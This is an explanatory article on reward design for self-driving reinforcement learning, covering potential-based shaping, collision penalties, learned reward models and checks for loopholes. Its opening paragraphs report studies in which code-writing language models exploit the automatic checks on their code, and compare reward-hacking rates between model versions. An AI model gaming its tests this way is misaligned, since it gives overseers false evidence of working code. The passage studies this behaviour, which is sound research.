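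Later tests of this idea have mostly involved language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in models that write code, which openly exploited the automatic checks on their code only above a certain size, once they could also predict what the checks would accept. *SimHack* (2026) presents a way to predict, before the full training run, when reward hacking will begin. Its predictions tracked changes in model size, learning rate and the order of training examples.

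These results fit the pattern that Pan and colleagues found, but don't establish a general law. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models, because exploit rates also depend on how much access the models had to the scoring code and what the testers counted as an exploit. In one comparison it cites, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tests 0.6% of the time, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. Since both belong to the same model family, this suggests that training on a reward is a likelier cause than size.

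## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer may reward a car for staying near the lane centre because its position matters, or only to help a policy that can't yet steer. Knox and colleagues distinguish the *true reward*, which measures outcomes such as reaching the destination or colliding, from a *shaping reward*, which is added to it to guide learning.

Mixing shaping terms with the terms that define good driving can make the best policy worse. A penalty for changing lanes, used in one of the rewards Knox and colleagues reviewed, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Jaritz and colleagues, whose racing reward is also in that review, reported that their cars missed the fastest line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that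 in traffic, a lane-centre term helps a car learn to stay on the road, but combined with safety rewards it can leave the car stuck behind slow vehicles.

### Rewarding changes instead of positions

Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to add hints without this side effect in 1999. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the *potential*, that assigns a number to every state. Each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

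$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged, a result that Grześ (2017) restates and refines in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The potential can be any function of the state, even a badly misleading one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) note in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that, without extra knowledge of the environment, no other form of shaping can guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

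Suppose $\Phi$ is 1 in a band around the lane centre, 0.5 in the bands on either side and 0 at the edge. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one step earns:

| From | To centre | To middle band | To edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | −0.01 | −0.505 | −1 |
| Middle band | 0.49 | −0.005 | −0.5 |
| Edge | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0 |

A car that moves from the middle band to the centre and immediately back gets a shaping reward of 0.49 and then one of −0.505, which total about −0.01 after discounting. Staying in the middle band for both steps gives exactly the same total, so the car gains nothing by weaving in and out.

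A car that parked in the centre forever would earn a discounted total of 100 from a plain bonus of 1 per step. With potential-based shaping, a car that moves from the middle band to the centre and parks there gets 0.49 once and −0.01 per step afterwards, for a discounted total of −0.5. A car that stays in the middle band forever also gets −0.5.

The totals agree because the added terms cancel along any trajectory:

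$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Step $t$ adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts the same amount, so only the first and last terms remain. The first term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends on the starting state, which the policy can't influence. Since the cancellation holds for every trajectory, it also applies to policies that use only part of the state, such as a camera image.

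The final term, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$, does depend on the policy. Grześ gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Entering the first earns $100 + 10\gamma$ and entering the second earns $1000\gamma$, so for any discount factor above about 0.1 the best policy under the shaped reward is to enter the second. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops fixes this, and it must be done even when the episode stops only because time has run out.

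Time limits matter most when episodes are short. In highway-env's 40-step episodes, $0.99^{40}$ is 0.67, so without this rule a car in the centre band at the last step would keep 0.67 more than a car at the edge. This would reward steering to the centre just before the end.

### The potential as a first guess

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values start at the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess at the return from each state, which experience then corrects. In the lane example, the guess is that a car in the centre will earn 0.5 more over the rest of the drive than a car in the middle band.

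The ideal potential would be the best achievable return from each state, because each step's reward would then immediately show whether the action was a mistake. Nobody knows that function in advance, but it suggests how large the potential should be. If a complete route is worth 100 points, as in CaRL, a difference of 0.5 in potential gives the planner very little guidance.

Like the stepped lane rewards, a piecewise-constant potential doesn't guide the car towards the centre while it stays within a band. A potential that decreases linearly from the centre of the lane to its edge would respond to every sideways movement and still leave the best policy unchanged.

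The best policy stays the same even if the designer changes the potential during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result from earlier work to keep improving the potential throughout training.

### Why learning can still fail

A policy in training is rarely optimal, and shaping can change what it learns along the way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in 160 runs of PPO on small grid mazes. In the harder maze, the policy saw only a small area around itself, had to find the single gap in a line of lava, and earned a reward only at the goal. These are the results with the larger of two fields of view, with ten runs per row:

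| Added reward | Average success rate over training | Runs that never learned | Early training episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1 | 22.5% |
| Potential: straight-line distance | 0.45 | 3 | 53.3% |
| Potential: shortest open path | 0.84 | 0 | 28.9% |
| Plain bonus for getting closer | 0.00 | 10 | 7.7% |

Both potentials preserve the best policy, but only the one based on the shortest path clearly helped. Straight-line distance can draw the policy towards the lava instead of the gap. For a car, this suggests measuring distance along the route, since a destination across a river may be close in a straight line but several kilometres away by road.

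The extra deaths come from the rule that the potential must be 0 in every final state. The potentials here rose from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, but had to be 0 in the lava too. Halfway along, a step into the lava therefore earned an immediate 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12 with the straight-line potential. The shaping adds up to the same amount over a whole episode either way, but early in training the policy did not yet reflect that. A driving potential equal to minus the remaining distance would reward crashes in the same way.

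Adding a constant to the potential changes these immediate rewards without changing the best policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this for a different problem, in an easier maze with a smaller field of view. There, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential looped and never learned, while every run without shaping learned. The negative potential gave a small bonus for standing still at each step, and this looked like the cause. Adding the constant turned the bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

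The plain bonus failed because it rewarded the policy for moving closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. Going back and forth between two neighbouring cells therefore earned about 2 in discounted reward, while reaching the goal earned less than 1.

A progress reward can have the same flaw. The reward in *Beyond Policy Support* counts driving backwards as zero progress, so a car stuck behind an obstacle could reverse and earn reward for the same few metres again, if the simulator allowed reversing. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) avoids this by rewarding the car's position along the track minus its position one step earlier. Reversing then loses as much reward as driving the stretch again would gain. This is a potential difference without the discount factor, although the racecar uses it as its main reward rather than as a shaping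 term.

Potential-based shaping also hurt learning in another gridworld, where *RECREG* (2026) found that it made training less stable and led to a worse final policy. With a different algorithm, the policy collapsed into staying safe and earning nothing. Both experiments are far simpler than driving, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often they would happen with a driving policy.

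### When comfort matters for its own sake

Potential-based shaping can't make an optimal policy drive more comfortably, because the shaping terms cancel. A jolt lowers the potential, but the car regains the lost reward as soon as it drives smoothly again.

This makes one of the few driving methods built on potentials rather puzzling. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, trained cars to complete a lap without hitting the walls. The true reward is 1 for finishing the lap. With one safety requirement and five comfort requirements, their potential works out as

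$$\Psi = S + S L + S L \sum_{i=1}^{5} c_i$$

where $S$ is 1 if the car is clear of the walls and 0 otherwise, $L$ is the share of the lap completed, and each $c_i$ is a score from 0 to 1 for a requirement such as smooth steering. The formula puts gates inside a potential, so comfort counts for more as the lap progresses and for nothing after a collision.

Berducci and colleagues report faster learning and more comfortable driving than with competing methods, and they ran the trained policies on small physical race cars. They also claim that the shaping preserves the optimal policy, but if so, the improvement in comfort is odd.

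One explanation is that the true reward is the same for all safe, complete laps, so shaping could steer training towards the smoother ones without violating the theorem. But the printed formula departs from the theorem in two ways. One is that it makes no exception for final states, so a lap that ends comfortably keeps a potential of 7, while one that ends with every comfort score at zero keeps 2, a difference of five times the reward for finishing.

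The formula also adds $\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$, without the discount factor. This is correct for the undiscounted returns that the proof assumes. If the learning algorithm discounts, however, part of the potential remains as a direct reward:

$$\Psi(s') - \Psi(s) = \left[\gamma\,\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)\right] + (1-\gamma)\,\Psi(s')$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is at most 0.07 per step, but it can add up to 7 over a long drive. Comfort may therefore have improved partly because the shaping changed the objective. A designer who wants comfort or clearance for its own sake should put it in the true reward, where its weight is visible.

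Several recent driving papers add their guidance directly, without a potential:

- *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) trains a policy to choose how far ahead on its path a race car should aim. The reward subtracts a penalty for departing from a rule of thumb. The paper calls this only a shaping signal, but a policy that finds a better distance than the rule still pays the penalty at every step.
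- *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) penalises distance from the lane centreline. Its separate lane-changing term is closer to a potential, since the car gains reward for moving sideways towards the ideal lane and loses it for moving away.
- *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* adds 2 to the reward for every demonstrated action. The demonstrations are imperfect, so the bonus can favour actions that the true reward would not.

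Potential-based shaping would have no effect on a planner trained with GRPO on whole trajectories. All the samples in a group start from the same state, so the shaping adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. An extra term can influence such training only if it changes the differences between the trajectories' rewards. *CARE-Drive* (2026) adds a progress term with a safety gate to PDMS and reports a score of 88.84, against 88.74 after the same training on PDMS alone. Doubling the term's weight lowered the score to slightly below that of PDMS alone, so these results are little evidence that the term helps.

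### A risk penalty without the guarantee

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, took the direct approach in CarRacing, a simple racing game seen from above, with obstacles on the track. They increased the penalty for each step near the edge or off the track from 1 to 200, and the bonus for reaching a new part of the track from 1 to 1.4. Both versions subtracted 600 for hitting an obstacle and 1 for every step. They trained three algorithms with each reward and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes:

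| Algorithm | Times off the track | Times near the edge | Total survival time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 → 0 | 47 → 42 | 1,628 → 1,693 |
| DDPG | 771 → 769 | 3,172 → 3,156 | 1,278 → 1,328 |
| PPO | 721 → 5 | 5,323 → 3,177 | 1,654 → 3,706 |

PPO improved greatly, while the other two barely changed. It is hard to attribute the improvement to the risk penalty, because Wu and colleagues also raised the limit on training episodes from 700 to 1,200 steps. Episodes also ended once their total reward fell to −400. With the new penalty, two or three steps at the edge (less than a tenth of a second) could end an episode, whereas the old reward allowed up to five seconds. The policy may have learned as much from the early endings as from the penalty. If the survival times are totals over 1,000 episodes, even the best policy averaged only 3.7 seconds per episode.

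A potential of −200 near the edge would have subtracted 198 points when the car entered that zone and added 200 when it left. The best policy under the old reward would have stayed the best, so the potential would not have corrected the old reward's mistake. That reward subtracted only 1 extra point for a step off the track, although Wu and colleagues describe leaving the track as a failure.

Their penalty therefore makes more sense as a correction to the true reward than as shaping. But its size is then hard to justify, because the planner loses as much reward for three steps near the edge as for hitting an obstacle.

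### Raising the collision weight gradually

Collision penalties create a similar conflict between the right objective and one that an unskilled policy can learn from. A realistic penalty may teach such a policy to stay parked, so CaRL keeps its terminal penalty small. But a small penalty can make dangerous driving acceptable. Knox and colleagues propose choosing a true reward that reflects a risk tolerance suitable for real roads, starting training with a much lower collision weight, and gradually raising it to the true value as the policy improves.

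Suppose a successful trip earns 1, a crash costs $w$ and a parked car gets 0. Driving beats parking only if the chance of a crash is below $1/(1+w)$:

| Collision weight $w$ | Highest crash risk at which driving beats parking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% |

At a weight of 1, a beginner policy that crashes on 30% of its trips still gains by driving, but at a weight of 9 it would do better to park. The designer should raise the weight to 9 only once the policy crashes on fewer than 10% of trips. If the policy never becomes safe enough for the final weight, parking is the right result, because the car is not fit to drive by the designer's standard.

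Changing the collision weight during training changes which policy is best, unlike changing a potential. The objective is correct only once the weight reaches its true value, so training has to continue long enough after that for the policy to unlearn the risky behavior it learned earlier. Knox and colleagues suggested this schedule but did not test it. It would probably have little effect under ordinary GRPO, which largely cancels the effect of a larger collision penalty.

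## Choosing the breakpoints and weights, and testing them

A piecewise reward needs numbers for where each segment starts, how steeply it rises or falls, and how much each term counts. Designers take these numbers from traffic law and vehicle physics, find them by trial and error, draw them at random during training, or let another model write or learn them. All these methods leave some numbers to judgement, so the finished reward needs testing.

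### Law, physics and trial and error

Traffic law supplies breakpoints but hardly any weights. If the limit is 50 km/h, the designer knows where the speed term should change but still has to decide how much reward a car loses at 55 km/h. Knox and colleagues considered using legal penalties as a reward term, but fines, time spent dealing with police and courts, and prison have no obvious common unit. These penalties also leave out the harm to other people.

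Stopping distances help determine where a distance penalty should begin. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car can brake at up to about 6.9 m/s², so it needs at least 14 m to stop from 50 km/h. At a gentler 3 m/s², it needs 32 m. A penalty that begins 10 m before a stationary obstacle therefore begins too late at this speed. The choice of 14 m, 32 m or a longer distance depends on how often passengers should have to put up with hard braking, which can't be calculated from physics.

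A breakpoint also has to suit the actions the planner can take. Rowe and colleagues penalise jerk above 5 m/s³, but the policy they train with this reward can choose only −15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ along the direction of travel and −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ sideways. Only the hardest braking exceeds the threshold, so any threshold from 4 to just below 15 m/s³ should have the same effect.

Weights mostly come from trial and error. Knox and colleagues asked designers of published driving rewards how they chose those rewards. All eight who described their process started with a weighted sum, trained a policy, and adjusted the weights or terms until the policy drove acceptably.

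Tuning a reward this way fits it to one algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers judge each version after a short run and then train the final policy for longer, which gives it more time to find loopholes. Later comparisons between algorithms also favour the one used for tuning.

They accept trial and error in two situations. One is tuning a separate shaping reward, which only aids learning. The other is when watching a policy changes the designer's view of what good driving is. For example, if a trained car tailgates and the designer realises that the reward ignores following distance, adding a term for it corrects the objective. By contrast, cutting the collision penalty because the car won't move off makes learning easier but the objective worse.

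### Leaving the weights open until after training

Designers can postpone the choice of weights by drawing them at random for each simulated car and giving them to the policy as inputs, as Rowe and colleagues do. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used the same method on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy their policy on a real car. A collision with another vehicle at speed $v$, in m/s, changes the reward by

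$$-C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

and each car draws its own $C$ between 0 and 1. Some cars therefore largely ignore collisions while others go to great lengths to avoid them, and the policy learns to drive among both.

The designer still has to choose the ranges and the breakpoints. Some breakpoints also vary between cars, such as how close a car must get to a waypoint or goal to count as having reached it. Others are fixed, and in both studies the comfort penalty starts at an acceleration of 3 m/s² for every car. Sisask and colleagues also have a breakpoint in the weight $C$ itself. A collision with another vehicle ends a car's run only if $C$ is at least 0.5, so a car with a lower weight can crash into another vehicle and keep collecting rewards.

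Someone must also pick the weights for the finished policy. Rowe and colleagues chose a setting that they call a "careful driver". These are some of its values:

| Penalty | Range in training | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Running a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Speeding | 0 to 1 | 0 |

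The careful driver has no penalty for speeding, probably because the simulator already caps the car's speed, so a penalty would have little effect. The cap is based on the human driver's speed rather than the legal limit. It equals the highest speed the human reached in the recording plus a tolerance, which is 5 m/s in the careful setting. If the human reached 50 km/h, the car can drive at up to 68 km/h.

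Sisask and colleagues set every penalty weight to its maximum for testing, a combination that was rare in training. The six weights were drawn independently, so fewer than one car in a million had all of them in the top tenth of their ranges. A neural network may generalise well from other combinations, but a designer who plans to use an extreme setting should test it separately or draw it more often in training.

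### Rewards that a model writes or learns

A language model can write the reward function as code. Eureka, an early system of this kind, trains policies on many generated rewards and uses a numerical measure of success to choose the best reward. Some driving systems, such as REvolve (2024), have instead relied on people to judge the trained policies.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, reduced the human part of the work for a racing game. Their system repeats four steps:

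1. A language model reads a description of the task and a list of the available variables, and writes several rewards. Each is a weighted sum of simple terms, and the model chooses the weights too.
2. A filter discards the rewards that agree least with earlier judgements about which of two recorded drives was better.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each remaining reward.
4. A model that can interpret video compares the policies in pairs. A person comments on the winner, and the comments and the winning code go into the next prompt.

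The filter saves a great deal of computing, because fully training one policy for this game takes about ten days. If a reward agrees with $P$ of $n$ earlier judgements, its score is

$$\sigma = \frac{2P - n}{n}$$

A reward that agrees with 80 of 100 judgements scores 0.6, and one that agrees with half scores 0, no better than chance.

To compare drives of different lengths, Ma and colleagues use the average reward per step. This could hide the problem of cars crashing to escape further penalties. Suppose again that a car loses 0.1 per step for being off centre and 10 for a crash. Driving off centre for 500 steps averages −0.1 and crashing at once averages −10, so the reward would pass the filter. But the totals are −50 and −10, so training without discounting would favour the crash.

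Ma and colleagues report that the method can produce agents competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward function that experts had refined over a long time. The method still relies on trial and error, and the system evaluates each reward after a fifth of the final training time. People still have to write the goal and comment on the results. The goal would be harder to write for everyday driving than for a race, because it has to cover how much risk is acceptable.

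Another approach is to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores trajectories directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, built one that looks at an image from the front camera and a planned trajectory and predicts the PDMS subscores. This makes it possible to score scenes for which nobody has labelled the positions of other cars. The model also predicts two scores that PDMS lacks:

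- Command following is 1 if the trajectory ends within a set sideways distance of where the human driver ended up, and 0 otherwise.
- Legality is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for doing neither.

The breakpoints still affect the reward model because its training labels contain them. Rules produce the labels for command following and PDMS, and a larger vision-language model labels legality. In tests, the reward model matched 97.6% of the legality labels, but this measures agreement with the larger model, not with traffic law. It was right about collisions in 80.6% of cases and about the drivable area in 81.2%.

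That is accurate enough to be useful in training. Chen and colleagues trained a planner on different rewards and tested it in Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA scenarios. Higher is better in every column:

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Plus predicted PDMS | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Plus rule-based PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
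| Plus rule-based PDMS, predicted command following and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The reward model achieved about three quarters of the gain from the rule-based score, although it wasn't trained on this simulator. But comfort fell sharply with all three rewards, and it fell most with the reward that raised the driving score most. The reward model can't be the main cause, since comfort fell more with the rule-based score. The PDMS comfort check is a more likely cause, because almost every trajectory passes it. Chen and colleagues left comfort out of their test of the reward model because the comfort label is nearly always 1.

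The reward model was less successful at choosing among finished plans. With four trajectories per scene from a strong planner, perfect choices would have raised PDMS from 90.3 to 93.0, but the model's choices raised it only to 90.5. Progress rose from 84.4 to 87.1, while the subscores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision all fell slightly. Errors in a reward probably matter more when choosing among plans than in training, where they can partly average out over many examples.

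### When the exact weights matter

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that ranks up to 128 candidate trajectories and takes into account how other drivers might respond. The planner's reward has penalties for collisions and for getting too close, a progress term and a pass-or-fail comfort term. On difficult nuPlan scenes, changing the weights had only a minor effect on the score. Removing a whole term lowered the score more, and removing progress lowered it the most. Removing the collision terms did more damage in scenes with lane changes in traffic than in the other scenes.

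This is plausible for a planner that ranks candidates, because a new weight changes its choice only if it puts a different candidate first. In the highway example at the beginning, the weight for keeping right could rise from 0.1 to 0.7 and changing lanes would still rank above following. Distelzweig and colleagues also generate candidates that already respect the road, the direction of travel and the speed limit, so less depends on the reward.

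Distelzweig and colleagues kept their weights within ratios they considered reasonable and never weighted comfort above progress, so their results don't show that any weights will work. They also did not train a policy on the reward. In training, small differences add up over many steps. When Srinivasan and colleagues made the reward for speed too large, the trained car soon crashed.

A flaw in the weights can also go unnoticed when a planner does well on a benchmark. In the published settings, a predicted collision and a trajectory that merely comes too close both receive a penalty of 1.5. If every candidate comes too close to another car and some of them hit it, they all receive the same penalty, and the choice between a crash and a near miss depends on the progress and comfort terms.

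### Eight checks for a finished reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that need no particular learning algorithm. Failing one of the first four means that the reward has a fault. Failing one of the last four is a warning. Applied to piecewise rewards, they amount to the following:

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | A segment that rewards a way of driving, such as staying centred, instead of an outcome |
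| 2. Wrong order of preference | Two trajectories that people and the reward would rank differently |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | A collision penalty that is too small compared with the reward for progress |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | A way to stay on the better side of a breakpoint without doing what it is for |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that no segment measures |
| 6. Redundant attributes | One event that lowers the reward through two segments |
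| 7. Trial-and-error design | Breakpoints or weights that someone adjusted until one algorithm learned |
| 8. Incomplete description | A missing formula, discount factor, time step or stopping condition |

Potential-based shaping passes the first check. Moving a breakpoint can sometimes help too. Jaritz and colleagues, whose racing cars stuck to the middle of the track, also tried a reward with no position penalty until the car is more than half the road's width from the centre. The penalty then applies to an outcome, leaving the road, and the car can choose its own line.

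For the second check, it helps to compare the penalties for every way an episode can end. Wang and colleagues (2020), whose reward Knox and colleagues reproduce, subtract 50 for a collision or for running out of time, 10 for running a red light and 1 for driving in the wrong lane, and each of these ends the episode. A car stuck behind an obstacle as time runs out therefore loses 50 if it waits but only 1 if it swerves into the wrong lane, not counting the other rewards it collects in the meantime.

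Even a simple progress term can fail this check. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 50% progress, but most passengers would prefer the second. Adding a jump in reward at the destination ranks the second taxi higher. If progress adds up to 0.5 and arrival adds another 0.5, the first taxi averages 0.25 and the second 0.5.

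Sisask and colleagues found a clear loophole of the kind described in the fourth check. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalises a car for crossing it. The policy sometimes drove around the end of the line through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in CARLA.

The other 84% came from a mismatch between the breakpoints used in training and in CARLA. In training, a car breaks the rule only if it touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red when the car has crossed the line but isn't yet fully inside the junction. Training gave the policy no incentive to avoid this second case. It is unclear why the policy learned to exploit this gap, since Gigaflow, the earlier system this work followed, seems to have modelled lights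 in much the same way and ran very few red lights.

They also left out one attribute on purpose. Their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the reward has no penalty for driving past either. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62% happened when the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, the car stopped for other traffic, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous. The collision penalty had therefore taught the policy to yield most of the time, but not reliably enough to replace a stop-sign penalty.

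Penalizing the same event more than once can be harmless, but the designer should know the total penalty. In PDMS, for example, a planner that hits a static object has its score halved and usually also loses the points for time to collision.

### What the 2021 survey found

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. The results describe an early period of the field and may not apply to current reward functions.

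At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, and two more arguably did. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these 13 in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two came from papers that acknowledged using it.

They then compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine rewards had enough detail for this, and seven of them ranked the crash higher. An example is a piecewise reward by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), which gives a car at speed $v$, in m/s,

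$$\min(v,\; 10 - v)$$

every tenth of a second. The reward peaks at 5 when the car drives at 5 m/s. A constant penalty of 0.1 per step encourages it to arrive quickly, and a collision costs 10. The car can earn that back in about 0.2 seconds of driving at its best speed. If it drives straight at 5 m/s for 25 seconds and then crashes, it gets 1,215 points, while a car that stays parked for the full 50 seconds gets −50.

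The remaining two rewards ranked the crash last but accepted far too much risk. By the calculation below, none of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

### How much crash risk a reward accepts

This calculation finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, they tie when

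$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

There are then $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash. The crash itself comes after half a trip, so a trip of length $L$ gives

$$\text{distance per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

Suppose a parked car gets 0, a completed 10 km trip adds 10, and a crash subtracts 20. A car that crashes halfway gets 5 − 20 = −15. If the car completes each trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, its expected return equals the parked car's at $p = 0.6$. At that point it completes 1.5 trips per crash and drives (1.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 20 km per crash. Any policy that averages more than 20 km per crash scores better than leaving the car parked.

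With a reward of 1 point per kilometre, the crash penalty in points equals this break-even distance in kilometres, because the penalty cancels the reward for that much driving. To set the break-even distance at 500,000 km per crash, the designer needs a penalty of 500,000 points. A penalty of 100 points sets it at only 100 km, though it might look severe beside a reward of 1.

A time penalty lowers the safety standard a policy must meet for driving to score better than parking, because a parked car also loses points. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving among pedestrians, had the most cautious of the nine rewards. A collision at its average speed loses about 2,300 points, a successful 40 m trip loses about 31, and a car that stays parked until time runs out loses 120. Driving and parking therefore score the same at 25 successful trips per crash, or roughly 1 km of driving. Knox and colleagues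 give a smaller loss for the crash, apparently leaving out the part that depends on speed, and their figure would lower the distance to 0.2 km. They estimate that this reward would still favour driving over parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

By the same calculation, the 2026 reward by Sisask and colleagues still has this problem. Their cars receive 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints, which are about 70 m apart on a road with a 50 km/h limit. With the highest collision weight, a crash at that speed subtracts 2.4. A crash halfway through the route therefore scores −1.4, which is lower than a parked car's score, so the reward passes the second check. It fails the third because the break-even distance is only about 0.7 km per crash, ignoring the small rewards for lane position and movement.

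Failing this check doesn't mean the policy will crash that often. If a car can avoid a collision by giving up a little progress, even a modest penalty makes that worthwhile. The policy that Sisask and colleagues trained with a Transformer network was involved in 15 collisions with other vehicles across three sets of CARLA routes, which they consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record. In three of the 15, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In another, a different vehicle caused a head-on crash, and in one more, the car was already in collision when the route began. The low penalty matters when safety requires giving up a lot of progress, for example when the only safe choice is to wait for a long time or not to drive at all.

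A realistic penalty may teach an untrained policy never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues say, designers can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use shaping that they keep separate from the true reward, such as the gradually rising collision weight.

Starting from a policy that can already drive is more practical now than in 2021, since many planners learn from human drivers before any reinforcement learning. Even so, if a policy crashes once in 50,000 trips of 10 km, most batches of training data contain no crash, and a penalty of 500,000 makes the occasional batch with a crash very different from the rest. A designer may therefore have to train with a smaller penalty and use the realistic one to decide whether the finished policy is good enough. Reporting the returns under both penalties, as Knox and colleagues recommend for shaped rewards, would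 show how they differ.

The designer still has to choose the acceptable distance per crash. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would remove the need for separate weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose, for illustration, that one crash in a hundred is fatal and that a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to the passenger. Deaths alone would then add $116,000 to the average cost of a crash, so the break-even distance would be at least 116,000 km. A designer could estimate the fatality rate and the value of a kilometre from data, but the value of a comfortable ride would be harder to estimate.

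### A short test procedure

These checks can be combined into a procedure that takes little time compared with training:

1. **Rank trajectories by hand.** Write down perhaps twenty short drives, including an emergency stop, a detour over a solid line, a slow bump and a fast crash. Ask several people to rank them before anyone computes the scores. Where people agree with each other but not with the reward, change the reward. Where they disagree, someone has to make a decision and record it.
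2. **Compute the returns for idling and crashing.** Use the real time step, episode length and stopping conditions. Include a car that crashes at once, one that crashes halfway, one that stops just before the goal and one that never sets off. Calculate the break-even distance per crash, and repeat the comparison with the discount factor used in training, which can reverse the order.
3. **Probe each breakpoint from both sides.** For a speed limit of 15 m/s, score 14.9 and 15.1 to find the size of any jump, then 20 and 25 to see whether the reward still falls. For a line on a map, try going around it as well as across it. Check that the benchmark draws the line in the same place, and that the planner's available actions fall on both sides of each threshold.
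4. **After training, measure what the reward leaves out.** Choose these measures in advance. Zhu and colleagues used driving direction and the jitter of the planned path, and jerk below the comfort threshold would be another good choice. Compare the policy with its earlier version, and watch recordings of its failures.

If a recording shows bad behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest editing the trajectory as little as possible to remove that behaviour, then scoring both versions with the reward function. If the original gets the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole, and longer training is unlikely to help. If the edited version gets the higher return, the reward already favours the better behaviour, so the cause is more likely to be the training or what the policy can observe.
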